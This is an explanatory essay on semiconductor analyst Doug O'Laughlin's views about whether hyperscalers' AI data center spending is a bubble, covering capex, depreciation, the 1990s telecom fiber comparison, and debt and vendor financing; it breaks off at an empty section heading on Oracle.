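# Doug O'Laughlin on AI data center spending and whether it is a bubble

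## Doug O'Laughlin, capital expenditure and what counts as a bubble

Since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, a few American technology companies have been building data centers, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models, on a scale with few precedents. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, a quarterly tally on the blog Platformonomics, puts the 2026 spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720 billion to $740 billion. Investors and commentators disagree about whether the companies will earn that money back, and many doubters call the boom a bubble. Doug O'Laughlin, a semiconductor analyst, has written about this since 2023. He has compared the boom with the telecom boom of the 1990s, asked who is paying for the data centers, and judged whether AI revenue can repay the spending.

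According to his profile on Smartkarma, an investment research platform, O'Laughlin was an investment analyst at Bowie Capital, a Texas firm, before he founded the newsletter Fabricated Knowledge to study what the end of Moore's law (the long, steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip) would mean for semiconductor stocks. Readers pay $50 a month or $400 a year for the full archive, and Sidestack's directory entry *Fabricated Knowledge* lists more than 1,000 paying subscribers and 58,000 free ones. O'Laughlin is also president of SemiAnalysis, a research firm founded by Dylan Patel that publishes a newsletter and sells industry models, stock research and consulting. SemiAnalysis says its clients include hyperscalers (companies that run computing at the largest scale), "neoclouds" that rent out AI chips, hedge funds, private equity and venture capital firms, and government agencies.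 Longport's *Both Analyst and Investor* reports that most of the firm's newsletter subscribers pay nothing, that it makes most of its money from research and data, and that it expected annual revenue above $100 million, up from $20 million the year before. O'Laughlin's firm therefore sells to both the companies building data centers and the people investing in them, and it has grown with the boom. That is a reason for some caution about his optimism, though hedge funds also pay for good warnings. Patel told The Information that he published a pessimistic note on Nvidia's Rubin chips days after Nvidia's chief executive had praised him on stage.

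### Capex, depreciation and cash

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. A salary reduces profit in the year the company pays it, but the company spreads the cost of a long-lived asset over the years it expects to use it. The yearly charge against profit is called depreciation.

Suppose a company pays $100 billion upfront for equipment that brings in $30 billion a year before depreciation. If it expects the equipment to last six years, it charges $16.7 billion a year against profit and reports a first-year profit of $13.3 billion. If it expects three years, it charges $33.3 billion a year and reports a first-year loss of $3.3 billion. The machines, customers and cash are the same in both cases. But if the machines really are worthless after three years, the company will have collected $90 billion on an outlay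 of $100 billion.

Much of the dispute about AI profits depends on this estimate. Alphabet, Google's parent, said in October 2026 that servers and networking equipment made up about 65 percent of its spending on technical infrastructure and generally have useful lives of six years. The rest went on data centers, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years. Amazon's managers told investors that servers and networking equipment take a little under three years to earn back their cost and that servers last at least five or six years (quoted in UncoverAlpha, 2026, *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta Q2 earnings*). On those numbers, Amazon makes nearly all of its gain on a server after the third year. If new chips made the old ones uneconomic by then, Amazon would recover little more than its cost.

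Depreciation also lags spending, because a company starts charging it only when the asset is ready for use, and a data center can take years to build. Alphabet's capex rose from $52.5 billion in 2024 to $91.4 billion in 2025, an increase of about $39 billion, while its depreciation rose by only about $6 billion, to $21.1 billion. Profits during a building boom therefore look better than they will once depreciation catches up.

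Free cash flow, the cash a company takes in from operations less its capex, has no such delay. Alphabet's operations brought in $164.7 billion in 2025, which left free cash flow of about $73 billion. In the third quarter of 2026, its free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion, partly because of a European Commission fine and a bill for inventory. Amazon's and Meta's were also negative that quarter. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' combined free cash flow at $62.4 billion for the twelve months to September 2026, down from $209.1 billion a year earlier.

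How long a company can keep this up depends partly on its net debt, which is its debt minus its cash. At the end of 2025, Alphabet had $48.5 billion of notes outstanding and $126.8 billion in cash and securities it could readily sell. Its net cash of about $78 billion would cover many quarters like the third quarter of 2026. A company that starts with net debt has to persuade a lender much sooner.

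In the capital cycle, high returns attract investment, the investment creates excess capacity, and the excess capacity pushes returns down. The cycle is hard to avoid because building takes so long. Amazon begins spending on a data center two years before it can install servers. During those two years computing stays scarce and prices stay high, so rivals start building too. Much of the new capacity then reaches the market at the same time.

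In the summer of 2026 all four companies told investors that they limit this risk by committing early to land, buildings and power, but ordering the chips, which cost more, only a few months before they need them. UncoverAlpha concludes that large numbers of chips would be stranded only if demand vanished within one or two quarters. This approach does protect the companies, but less than it seems to, because each one sees its own orders and has to guess at everyone else's. Also, at the end of September 2026 Alphabet had future purchase commitments of $924 billion, plus $152 billion in leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. Those agreements run over several years and cover energy and inventory as well as computing capacity, but they still suggest that a hyperscaler can't simply stop spending.

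### What the hyperscalers have spent

The table gives capex by calendar year, rounded, in billions of dollars. The 2026 figures are the companies' guidance after the October earnings reports.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | – | 53 | 84 | 135 | 220 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 195–205 |
| Meta | – | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 29 | 41 | 76 | 118 | 170 |
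| Four companies | – | 155 | 251 | 416 | 720–740 |
| Five, with Oracle | 162 | – | – | 448 | – |

Alphabet's figures for 2022 to 2024 come from the cash flow statement in its annual report and count only cash purchases. Meta's 2025 figure matches the $72.2 billion that Meta (2026) reported, which includes principal payments on finance leases. (A finance lease is a rental that accountants treat much like a purchase on credit.) The other amounts for 2023 to 2025 come from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, which includes equipment under finance leases for Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. The *Retrospective* gives each company's 2025 capex and growth rates, from which the earlier figures for Meta and Microsoft and the 2024 figure for Amazon are calculated by division. Amazon's 2023 figure is the $155 billion that the July edition of Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026)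 gives for the four companies, minus the amounts for the other three. The totals that include Oracle come from the data site Voronoi. Subtracting Alphabet and Microsoft from its 2022 total leaves roughly $100 billion for Amazon, Meta and Oracle together.

Other published totals for 2025 differ by tens of billions of dollars, even for the same four companies. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) cites a Bloomberg calculation of $359 billion, while Goldman's *Big Tech will spend nearly $700 billion on AI this year* (2026) gives about $410 billion. Leases probably explain much of the difference, since Microsoft's finance leases alone came to $29 billion and many counts leave them out. The companies also define capex differently. The research organization Epoch AI found that Microsoft's headline figure includes new finance leases and equipment it has received but not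 yet paid for, Meta's includes the year's repayments on finance leases, and Alphabet's and Oracle's include only cash spending. Spending has still clearly risen. Epoch AI applied one definition to the filings of all five companies and estimated that their combined capex grew by 72 percent a year between the second quarter of 2023 and the end of 2025.

Not all of this money is for AI. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, accounted for $96.5 billion of the company's capex in 2025, and most of the remaining $38 billion went to the retail business, including its trucks and warehouses. Google's data centers serve Search and YouTube as well as AI models. None of the companies publishes how much of its capex is for AI.

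The 2026 guidance for Amazon and Microsoft also does not measure quite the same thing as the 2025 figures. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports the same guidance as the table. Amazon's $220 billion is cash only. Amazon raised it from about $200 billion because memory chips had become more expensive, so the extra money buys no additional computers. Microsoft's guidance fell from $190 billion in April to $175 billion in July, and Platformonomics listed the lower number with the remark "but still $190b". The likely reason is an accounting change. Microsoft lengthened the estimated life of its buildings from 15 to 25 years, so more of its future data center leases will count as operating leases, which are excluded from capex. Microsoft cut its guidance again in October, to $170 billion, because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

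Actual spending has kept pace with the plans. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon spent $78.7 billion, Alphabet $51.4 billion, Microsoft $45.2 billion and Meta $34.9 billion. Together they spent 84 percent more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend a combined trillion dollars in 2027.

### Four claims in one word

A bubble, in the broadest sense, is investment or asset prices based on expected returns that the assets cannot deliver. People who say AI is a bubble may mean at least four different things, and evidence against one is often not evidence against the others.

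They may mean that share prices are too high, with buyers paying more for the companies than future profits will justify. Share prices and demand for data centers can move in different directions. On October 29, 2026, Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 percent, the worst day in the company's history, just after it reported that cloud revenue had more than doubled. Chittum recounts that investors were worried about Google Search, where revenue had grown by 12 percent when analysts expected 15.

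People who call the spending a bubble may mean that the industry is building more capacity than anyone will use. The companies deny this. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October 2026 that demand still exceeded supply. Her statement is good evidence about demand in 2026, but it is weaker evidence about 2028, when data centers now under construction will be open. In *Big Tech’s $630 billion AI spree now rivals Sweden’s economy, unsettling investors* (Angelo, 2026), Brent Thill, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, argued that other buyers, including governments, would take any surplus. They might, but Thill does not say what price they would pay.

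The price of computing matters for a different claim, that the builders will earn less than their cost of capital, which is the return investors require from a project of that risk. UncoverAlpha calls the case for low returns "basically dead" because profit margins have risen during the boom, to about 39 percent at AWS and from 20.7 to 35.6 percent in a year at Google Cloud. Those margins are strong, and a collapse in the price of computing would have reduced them. But they measure profit per dollar of sales, while the claim is about profit per dollar invested. Platformonomics estimates that AWS's capex rose to more than 75 percent of its revenue in 2025. When each dollar of sales requires more equipment, margins can rise while the return on investment falls, and the companies have yet to record much of the depreciation on the new equipment.

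Finally, they may mean that the financing is fragile, because the builders depend on money that lenders or shareholders could withhold before the revenue comes in. This worry is separate from the worry about overbuilding. For example, in Angelo's article, Gil Luria, head of technology research at the financial firm D.A. Davidson, says that construction is keeping up with demand but that shareholders are uneasy because the companies are using up all their cash.

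One of the four claims can be true while the other three are false. Suppose a company builds a data center for $10 billion. The equipment lasts six years, and investors require a return of 9 percent a year. Customers rent every machine throughout, which brings in $2 billion a year after running costs. The company reports a profit, since depreciation is only $1.67 billion a year. But $2 billion a year for six years is a return of about 5.5 percent. To investors who require 9 percent, those payments are worth about $9 billion at the start, so the company has overpaid by about $1 billion. If it paid out of its own savings, no lender can push it into default. If its share price has already fallen to reflect the overpayment, the shares are not too expensive either.

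Suppose instead that the data center could earn $3 billion a year at full use, but the company never finds customers for a fifth of the machines, so it earns $2.4 billion. The company has built too much, but its return is still about 11.5 percent, well above what its investors require. It could still go bankrupt if it borrowed $8 billion of the cost and had to repay the loan after two years. By then it would have collected $4.8 billion and would need a new lender for the rest. If credit markets were closed that month, the creditors would take over the data center, even though it was worth building.

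## The comparison with the telecom and fiber boom

The American telecom boom of the late 1990s was a bubble in all four senses. Telecom shares were too expensive, the networks had far more capacity than anyone used, the price of carrying data collapsed, and most of the companies that built long-distance data networks went bankrupt. O'Laughlin described the boom and its collapse, and compared it with AI spending, in a November 2023 Fabricated Knowledge essay, "Lessons from History: The Rise and Fall of the Telecom Bubble".

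### O'Laughlin's 2023 essay

The essay begins in 1995, when the research network NSFNET shut down and left the internet to commercial carriers. That August, Netscape went public with the most popular web browser and almost no revenue. O'Laughlin dates the start of the speculative frenzy to that offering. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 then deregulated American telephone markets and opened them to new competitors, and more than a dozen companies raced to build fiber-optic networks.

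By 2002, according to the essay, only 2.7 percent of the fiber was in use, and the rest was dark fiber, which carries no traffic. The figure comes from the research firm TeleGeography, and Dreazen's *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut* (2002), a Wall Street Journal article, made it widely known. Dreazen also reported that the price of bandwidth had fallen by an average of 65 percent in each of the previous two years, which left it at about an eighth of what it had been.

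O'Laughlin preferred to compare AI spending with the telecom boom rather than AI start-ups with dot-com companies. In the opening of his essay, which the Telecom Digest moderator (2023) reposted as *The Rise and Fall of the Telecom Bubble*, he wrote that the "most direct analogy" was between the building of telecom capacity and "today's AI infrastructure spending splurge". He pointed out that the pure AI companies were private or had capped profits, so outsiders could see less of them than of the dot-coms. He expected many small AI companies to fail and thought that the eventual winners probably already existed. His expectation that some AI companies would succeed is compatible with the telecom comparison, since the internet changed the world even though most of the companies that laid its long-distance cables were ruined.

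The spending figures support his choice. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at the University of Minnesota who worked at AT&T's research laboratories during the boom, was among the first to question its traffic figures. His paper *Technology manias* (2008) puts the dot-coms' real capital investment at only $10 billion to $20 billion, and argues that Yahoo alone more than made up for the failures. It puts the telecom bubble at $150 billion, about 1.5 percent of GDP, and counts roughly $100 billion spent on long-distance fiber as waste. Alderson's *Are we really repeating the telecoms crash with AI datacenters?* gives a much higher telecom total, about $2 trillion for 1995 to 2000. The four hyperscalers plan to spend nearly five times Odlyzko's total in 2026 alone, before adjusting for inflation, but that is still well below Alderson's.

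### How the demand forecasts went wrong

The carriers built for a growth rate that the internet had reached only briefly. UUNet, an internet provider owned by the telecom company WorldCom, claimed that traffic was doubling every 100 days. At that rate, traffic would grow about 12.6-fold in a year and nearly 2,000-fold in three years. It was actually doubling about once a year, which comes to eightfold growth in three years. A carrier that built for the claimed rate would have had about 250 times the capacity it needed after three years.

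The claim had once been roughly true. Odlyzko told Dreazen that internet use grew by about 1,000 percent a year in 1995 and 1996, when web browsers and flat-rate pricing brought in the general public. Growth then slowed to about 100 percent, but people kept repeating the old number. Dreazen found that government reports repeating it had no source except WorldCom, and people familiar with the matter told Dreazen that UUNet counted capacity as traffic. Odlyzko says in *historical query concerning the Internet bubble* (2010) that UUNet's executives were mostly describing their own company's capacity. In both accounts, people mistook growth in one company's capacity for growth in customer demand.

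Even the correct growth rate for internet traffic overstated the growth in total demand, because the internet was a small part of what the networks carried. Odlyzko's lecture *What caused the telecom crash* breaks down American long-distance bandwidth at the end of 1997. Internet traffic used 10 percent and was doubling every year. Private lines and similar business services used 45 percent and were growing by 40 percent a year, and voice calls used the other 45 percent and were growing by 10 percent a year. At those rates, 100 units of total bandwidth would grow to about 399 in four years, with 160 for the internet, about 173 for private lines and about 66 for voice. This matches the fourfold growth in demand that Odlyzko reports from the end of 1997 to the end of 2001.

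Over the same four years, the mileage of long-distance fiber grew fivefold. That alone would have been only slightly too much. But equipment makers had also learned to send many colors of light down one strand, which raised the capacity of each strand about a hundredfold. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, and most of the glut came from the better equipment.

Customers kept buying telecom services through the bust. Odlyzko notes that total revenue from those services was still rising, and that the real crash was among the suppliers. So even strong evidence that people want AI doesn't establish whether the data centers will pay for themselves.

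### Odlyzko's reply

Dave Täht, a network engineer, shared O'Laughlin's essay with a mailing list for network operators on November 12, 2023. Odlyzko (2023) replied the next day under the subject line *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*. He called the essay "very good" but thought it too hard on Global Crossing, which laid cables under the Atlantic and later went bankrupt. O'Laughlin had written that the company "was essentially a fundraising scheme looking for a problem."

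According to Odlyzko, Global Crossing had a real business plan. It built the first transatlantic cable that did not belong to a consortium of established phone companies, and it meant to sell capacity to newcomers whom those companies would otherwise have overcharged. It correctly assumed that demand would double about once a year, but it wrongly expected rivals to struggle to get undersea fiber, cable-laying ships and permits. Many competitors who believed the myth of astronomical growth got them without much trouble and laid their own cables. Global Crossing made things worse by expanding into networks on land.

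Gerald Faulhaber, a professor at the Wharton School, gave Knowledge at Wharton a simpler explanation, that everyone had overestimated demand. That fairly describes the industry, but Odlyzko is a better source on this company because he learned about its assumptions while consulting on lawsuits after the crash.

Odlyzko's correction makes the analogy more worrying for the hyperscalers, because a company can forecast demand correctly and still lose money if its competitors forecast badly. A chip shortage might limit how much those competitors can build. According to the episode summary of Dwarkesh Podcast's *Deep Dive on the 3 Big Bottlenecks to Scaling AI Compute* (2026), Dylan Patel, O'Laughlin's colleague at SemiAnalysis, expects the main limit by 2030 to be the supply of advanced lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. This could cap new AI computing at perhaps 200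 gigawatts a year. Such a limit is much harder to overcome than a shortage of cable ships, but 200 gigawatts is roughly the output of 200 nuclear reactors, so the cap would leave plenty of room for a glut.

### Dark fiber and busy chips

The clearest difference between the two booms is that most of the fiber laid in the dot-com years sat unused, while AI chips are in heavy use. Near the end of *Doug O'Laughlin Thinks Microsoft is OUT of the AI Race* (2026), an interview on the technology talk show TBPN, a host contrasted the unused fiber with graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) running at full capacity. O'Laughlin called this "a pretty good counterpoint" and added that prices for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, had "massively firmed up", as had those for the newer B200. He said that what customers did with the chips was their own issue.

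O'Laughlin's evidence about prices is stronger than the claim about utilization. In a 2010 message, *summary on Internet traffic growth myths*, Odlyzko recalls that almost all telecom executives were convinced their data networks were congested, when the networks were lightly used. Engineers would report 80 percent utilization without explaining that they meant the busiest hour on one crucial link, because the number helped them get money for upgrades. A claim that GPUs are "full" can be just as misleading, since a customer may rent a chip around the clock and leave it idle half the time. A firm rental price is harder to misread, because if many owners had chips they could not rent out, some of them would cut their prices.

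Still, the comparison is between chips in the middle of a boom and fiber after a crash. The telecom boom also had a shortage. Odlyzko's correspondents told him that a lack of equipment and connections held back traffic in 1997, and that carriers then added capacity very quickly in 1997 and 1998. Busy chips in February 2026 therefore don't rule out a later glut.

The 2.7 percent figure also exaggerates how much money the carriers wasted. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* explains that the glass was a small part of the cost of a network. Carriers spent much more on digging and rights of way, so it made sense to put up to 432 strands in a cable, then light them and add the expensive electronics in stages as customers arrived. A sensible carrier would have had a lot of dark fiber even with a perfect forecast.

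Nobody buys spare GPUs the way telecom companies laid spare fiber, because idle servers are expensive. High chip use does make AI spending safer than fiber was, but by less than the gap between 2.7 percent of fiber in use and "maxed out" GPUs suggests. In an AI glut, even a fairly small share of idle chips could mean a large loss.

### How long the assets last

Surplus cable can sit unused until customers need it. TechCentral.ie's *The AI boom's infrastructure problem* calls it "passive and patient", whereas idle servers use electricity and lose value. Sources disagree about whether the boom's dark fiber was eventually used. ISE Magazine's *The Perils of Irrational Exuberance* says that the world's networks eventually used all of it. Odlyzko's impression is that much of it stayed dark because better fiber came along, and that some carriers pulled the new fiber through empty conduits left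 over from the boom. On his account, the conduits were the most durable thing the carriers bought. He asked the mailing list for hard data, so the question remains open.

Like a telecom network, a data center has both long-lived and short-lived parts. The building and its power connection can serve several generations of chips, but on Alphabet's figures most of the money goes on the shorter-lived parts, whereas most telecom spending went on things that lasted.

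Alderson argues that an AI glut would be milder than the telecom one because growing demand would absorb the surplus, leaving the industry with perhaps "3 years of runway instead of 1 year". That would be a good answer for fiber, but a server with a useful life of six years loses half of it if it waits three years for a customer, and must then compete with newer machines. By Alderson's figure, the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by about 40 percent a year, so a chip three years newer does about 2.7 times as much work with the same electricity.

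Some people think the useful life of AI chips is much shorter than six years. In *Depreciation* (2025), on DSHR's Blog, David Rosenthal compares them with bitcoin mining machines, which had an estimated economic life of 16 months even though miners assumed five years in their accounts. Bitcoin is an extreme case because the network pays out the same number of coins however many machines compete for them, so every new machine takes income from the old ones. AI customers, by contrast, can buy more computing when it gets cheaper.

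A chip's useful life also depends on demand. The summary of Patel's interview in Web Directions' *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* contrasts an estimate of two to three years, based on how fast chips improve, with more than five years when computing is scarce. An owner keeps an old chip running as long as the rent exceeds the cost of power and upkeep. In a shortage, customers will rent almost anything, which is why a chip from 2022 could hold its price in 2026. In a glut, rents fall, and the least efficient chips no longer earn enough to cover the cost of their power. Overbuilding would therefore leave some chips idle and shorten the useful lives of the rest, which makes AI spending clearly riskier in this respect than fiber spending was.

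Alderson's argument about the speed of technical progress is stronger. Improvement of 40 percent a year compounds to about 3.8 times in four years, compared with a hundredfold for fiber equipment. New telecom equipment also multiplied the capacity of cable already in the ground, whereas a new chip doesn't increase the capacity of an old one. Both differences make a sudden glut less likely. Better software, however, can increase the output of every installed chip at once. Alderson considers an efficiency breakthrough, in models or in specialized chips, the biggest risk to the current buildings, and notes that "this is exactly what happened in the fibre boom".

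### Borrowers and incumbents

Many of the fiber builders were new companies that needed to keep borrowing. The hyperscalers had large profits before they began building for AI, which IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025) treats as a key difference from the telecom boom. This difference is the best reason to think that overbuilding would lower profits rather than cause a wave of bankruptcies. The hyperscalers' advantage is shrinking, since they borrowed far more in 2026 than in 2025, and smaller companies that depend on renting out chips do not share it.

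A profitable company depends less on lenders, but it can still misjudge demand. Telecom carriers with no cash had to stop laying fiber when they could no longer sell bonds, whereas a hyperscaler that has misjudged demand can use its profits to keep building for longer, and so can its rivals.

Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles* argues that the telecom bankruptcies left later internet companies with practically free network capacity, though the people who had paid for the fiber did not benefit. An AI crash would probably leave less for others to use, because solvent hyperscalers would keep their data centers, and many of the chips would be too old to be worth running by the time anyone else could buy them cheaply.

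## Who finances the spending and how long it can last

In an essay and a TBPN interview in October 2025, O'Laughlin argued that the AI boom was at the stage the dot-com boom had reached in 1998, not 1999, and could run until the end of 2026. TBPN Digest's *Are we in a GPU bubble?* (2025), a machine-made summary of the essay, gives his main reasons: the Federal Reserve had just cut interest rates, productivity was rising, data centers had political support in many regions, and the companies paying for them were rich and could borrow cheaply.

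O'Laughlin chose 1998 because the Fed cut rates that September and the Nasdaq share index then nearly tripled before peaking in March 2000, a little over 17 months after the cut. The Fed cut rates again in September 2025. The same interval would put the next peak in late February 2027, so he was slightly cautious with his date.

But one precedent is weak evidence. The Fed also cut rates in September 2007, and American share prices peaked three weeks later, just before a severe recession. The forecast therefore depends mostly on his other reasons.

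### Interest rates, productivity and politics

The economist Paul Krugman, in *Warning*, doubts that Fed policy matters much to AI investment, because interest rates have little effect on the value of assets that soon become obsolete. Suppose two assets each bring in $1 billion a year, one for six years and the other for 30. If the return that investors require falls from 9 to 8 percent, the value of the 30-year asset rises by 9.6 percent and that of the six-year asset by only 3.1 percent. Most of the money spent on a data center goes to equipment with a short life, like the six-year asset.

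Events have supported Krugman's view. Patterson and Mallaby said in *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, that by August 2026 investors expected the Fed to raise rates and the yield on 30-year Treasury bonds had recently reached 5.31 percent, the highest since 2007. The hyperscalers still kept increasing their spending, but rates matter more to a company that has to keep finding new lenders.

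O'Laughlin pointed to GDP growth of 3.8 percent in the second quarter of 2025 and to faster growth in productivity, or output per hour worked. If productivity reached new highs, he wrote, "there will be almost no limit to the justification of AI spending." This is a claim about what investors would believe, so it could come true even if AI contributed little to the productivity gains.

So far AI seems to have had little to do with recent productivity gains. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, find that AI's effect on productivity across the economy still appears small, and that the recent pickup probably has causes older than generative AI. Jason Furman (2026), a Harvard economist and former White House adviser, calls the signs of an effect "debatable and not large" in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, but he is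 still fairly optimistic. In an interview with Feng (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, he estimated that AI might have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019, and predicted that productivity growth would rise from about 1.5 percent a year to about 2.5 percent. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Feng that productivity growth had slowed in 2026.

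Even a real productivity boom would not guarantee that the investors get their money back, as the telecom carriers of the late 1990s discovered.

O'Laughlin's political argument was that companies were building wherever they could find power, so many counties shared in the money and no natural group of opponents had united against the spending. That argument has weakened since. In October 2026, Collyns (2026) wrote in *Data Centers* that the surge in investment was "sparking heated opposition". Building in more counties spreads the money, but it also puts more people near a data center. The federal government still supports the boom, with reservations. In August, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested that AI companies issue fewer long-term bonds, because their borrowing was competing with the government's.

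### The OPEC standoff

O'Laughlin's best reason for expecting the boom to last was the companies' wealth. According to TBPN Digest's *OpenAI is making itself too big to fail* (2025), a machine-made summary of the TBPN interview, he estimated that the hyperscalers together had about $200 billion a year in free cash flow. He compared them to OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries. OPEC's members all gain if they all limit production, because the price stays high, but each can earn more by pumping extra oil.

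Suppose two cloud companies would each earn $30 billion a year if both held back. If only one expands, it earns $40 billion and its rival earns $15 billion. If both expand, computing gets cheaper and each earns $20 billion. Each company earns more by expanding, whatever its rival does, so both expand and each earns $10 billion less than if both had held back. Restraint is even harder for American cloud companies to keep up than for OPEC's members, because antitrust law forbids them from agreeing on quotas as OPEC does.

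O'Laughlin expected Meta and Google to break ranks first by borrowing more, and Microsoft to be cautious. Meta had net debt of only $2.4 billion and Google had net cash of $56 billion, while Amazon had net debt of $58 billion and Oracle $94 billion. He also thought founder control would let Meta and Google borrow without opposition from their boards. Mark Zuckerberg does have that control at Meta. According to the summary, Sundar Pichai has the same power at Google, but he is a hired chief executive, and the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold the controlling votes.

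This was a good prediction. Meta sold $30 billion of bonds that same month, which roughly doubled its debt, according to IEEE ComSoc's *AI is more than a bubble; it's a data center debt bomb* (2025). The two companies O'Laughlin named also expect the fastest capex growth of the four in 2026. Company guidance has capex more than doubling at Alphabet and nearly doubling at Meta, compared with rises of about 63 percent at Amazon and 44 percent at Microsoft.

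### How much Meta and Google could borrow

O'Laughlin's estimate, as given in the interview summary, is that Meta and Google could free up $800 billion to $880 billion of credit by going to 1.5 turns of leverage, which can't be right. One turn of leverage is debt equal to a year's earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization (EBITDA). After using up their combined net cash of $53.6 billion, the two companies would need combined EBITDA of about $500 billion to $550 billion a year to reach that estimate.

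Their annual reports for 2024, the latest available at the time, show less than half of that. Operating income plus depreciation and amortization came to about $128 billion at Alphabet and $85 billion at Meta, or $213 billion together. On those earnings, 1.5 turns would free about $370 billion. Reaching even $800 billion would have taken 3.5 turns.

The summary may have applied a figure to two companies when O'Laughlin meant it for the whole group. Adding the four hyperscalers' capex to their free cash flow suggests that their operations brought in very roughly $460 billion to $625 billion a year at the time. The EBITDA that the estimate requires falls within that range.

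The error greatly changes how long the spending could last. Alphabet and Meta together plan to spend $330 billion to $350 billion in 2026. At that rate, credit of $800 billion to $880 billion would cover about two and a half years, and $370 billion would cover about one. Either sum would last longer in practice, because the companies pay for most of their capex from operations and borrow only the rest. Their earnings have also grown since 2024, so they could borrow more at 1.5 turns.

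### Borrowing in 2026

When O'Laughlin wrote his essay, Apple, Google, Amazon and Meta could borrow at about half a percentage point above the US government's rate, and Microsoft at 0.05 points above. Fortune (2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued about $121 billion of bonds in 2025, and that Wall Street expected $100 billion to $300 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. Borrowing passed the top of that range before the year was over, with IEEE ComSoc (2026) citing a Bank of America count of more than $300 billion in hyperscaler debt for 2026 to date.

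Lenders were still willing to lend in August, at least for short periods. Patterson and Mallaby report that a Meta bond with about four years to run paid 0.41 percentage points more than a comparable Treasury bond. That is no worse than the rate O'Laughlin had cited. Meta's bond due in 2066 paid 1.4 to 1.8 points more. Borrowing for decades was no longer nearly as cheap for Meta as for the government, though this isn't a sign of distress, because investors always want something extra for lending over 40 years.

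Relative to earnings, the hyperscalers' bond debt was also still below the average for large American companies. But bonds are only part of what they owe. In February 2026, Moody's found $662 billion of data center leases that had not yet begun, according to Fortune. Mallaby mentions a Wall Street Journal estimate of about $3 trillion in off-balance-sheet commitments at nine technology companies.

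For example, Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl set up a separate company that borrowed $27 billion to build Meta's Hyperion data center and rents it to Meta. The debt stays off Meta's balance sheet, although Meta's rent repays it. PREA Quarterly's *Where Are They Now?* (2026) reports that investors price the bond "closer to Treasuries than AI", and that deals like this one have pushed back when many data center loans come due. These deals have made the boom easier to finance, but they have also made net debt a poorer guide to how much more a company can borrow. O'Laughlin's figures for Meta and Google measured their financial strength fairly well in October 2025, but the same measure would overstate it a year later.

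The need for outside money will probably grow. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) estimates that data centers could require annual investment of 3.6 percent of GDP through 2032, increasingly financed through debt structures that hide risk. Furman puts current spending on data centers and their equipment at about 2.5 percent of GDP, or $840 billion a year, already a larger share than telecom reached in the 1990s.

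### OpenAI and its suppliers

O'Laughlin worried most about vendor financing, in which a supplier lends to or invests in a customer that buys its products. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a start-up, and the start-up spends the money on chips that cost the chipmaker $3 billion to make. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales and a $7 billion profit, and it owns shares that it values at $10 billion. If the start-up fails, the shares are worthless, and the chipmaker has given away chips that cost it $3 billion.

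OpenAI made two large deals with suppliers in the fall of 2025. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2025) describes a $100 billion vendor-financing deal with Nvidia for 10 gigawatts of computing, followed by an agreement to buy up to 6 gigawatts of chips from Nvidia's rival AMD. Nvidia would invest in OpenAI, and AMD gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy up to 10 percent of AMD at a price fixed in advance.

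O'Laughlin compared the AMD deal to a buy-one-get-one offer, since $40 billion of chip purchases would unlock about $20 billion of AMD shares for OpenAI. He said AMD had to give away shares to get customers at all, while Nvidia's customers were practically asking it to invest in them. Purchases by OpenAI's partners, such as Oracle, also counted toward the warrants, so OpenAI could earn AMD shares on chips that another company had paid for.

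The deal is less risky for AMD than a loan would be, because AMD gives up shares only as customers buy chips. If OpenAI ran out of money, AMD would lose future orders, but it would not also lose money it had lent, as equipment makers did when telecom carriers failed. However, the deal makes both companies harder to value. OpenAI's rebate is worth more when AMD's share price rises, and that price depends partly on whether investors expect OpenAI to follow through on its orders.

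O'Laughlin thought that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was deliberately tying suppliers to the company. He cited the old joke that a small debt to the bank is your problem and a huge one is the bank's problem. If enough chipmakers and cloud companies depended on OpenAI's orders, a shortage of cash at OpenAI would become a problem for all of them. TBPN's description of the episode includes the same argument. By Stratechery's count, OpenAI had made $1.4 trillion of deals while its reported revenue was $13 billion.

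There is good evidence that the fortunes of AI start-ups now affect their partners' reported earnings. David Rosenthal, blogging as dshr (2026), quotes an estimate that Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia reported $69.2 billion of non-operating gains in the first quarter of 2026, mostly paper profits on their investments. Those gains raised the quarterly earnings of the S&P 500 by about 12 percent. If OpenAI had to raise money at a lower valuation, some of the gains would turn into losses.

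The partners would not necessarily save OpenAI. The bank in the joke is a single lender, which either rescues its borrower or takes the loss, but OpenAI has many partners, and each would rather the others paid. A supplier can also stop lending. IEEE ComSoc's *Will Nvidia’s Retreat from Circular Financing Deals Curtail the AI CAPEX Infrastructure* argues that if Nvidia pulled back, AI labs and neoclouds would find it considerably harder to pay for their expansion.

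### Oracle and the weaker borrowers

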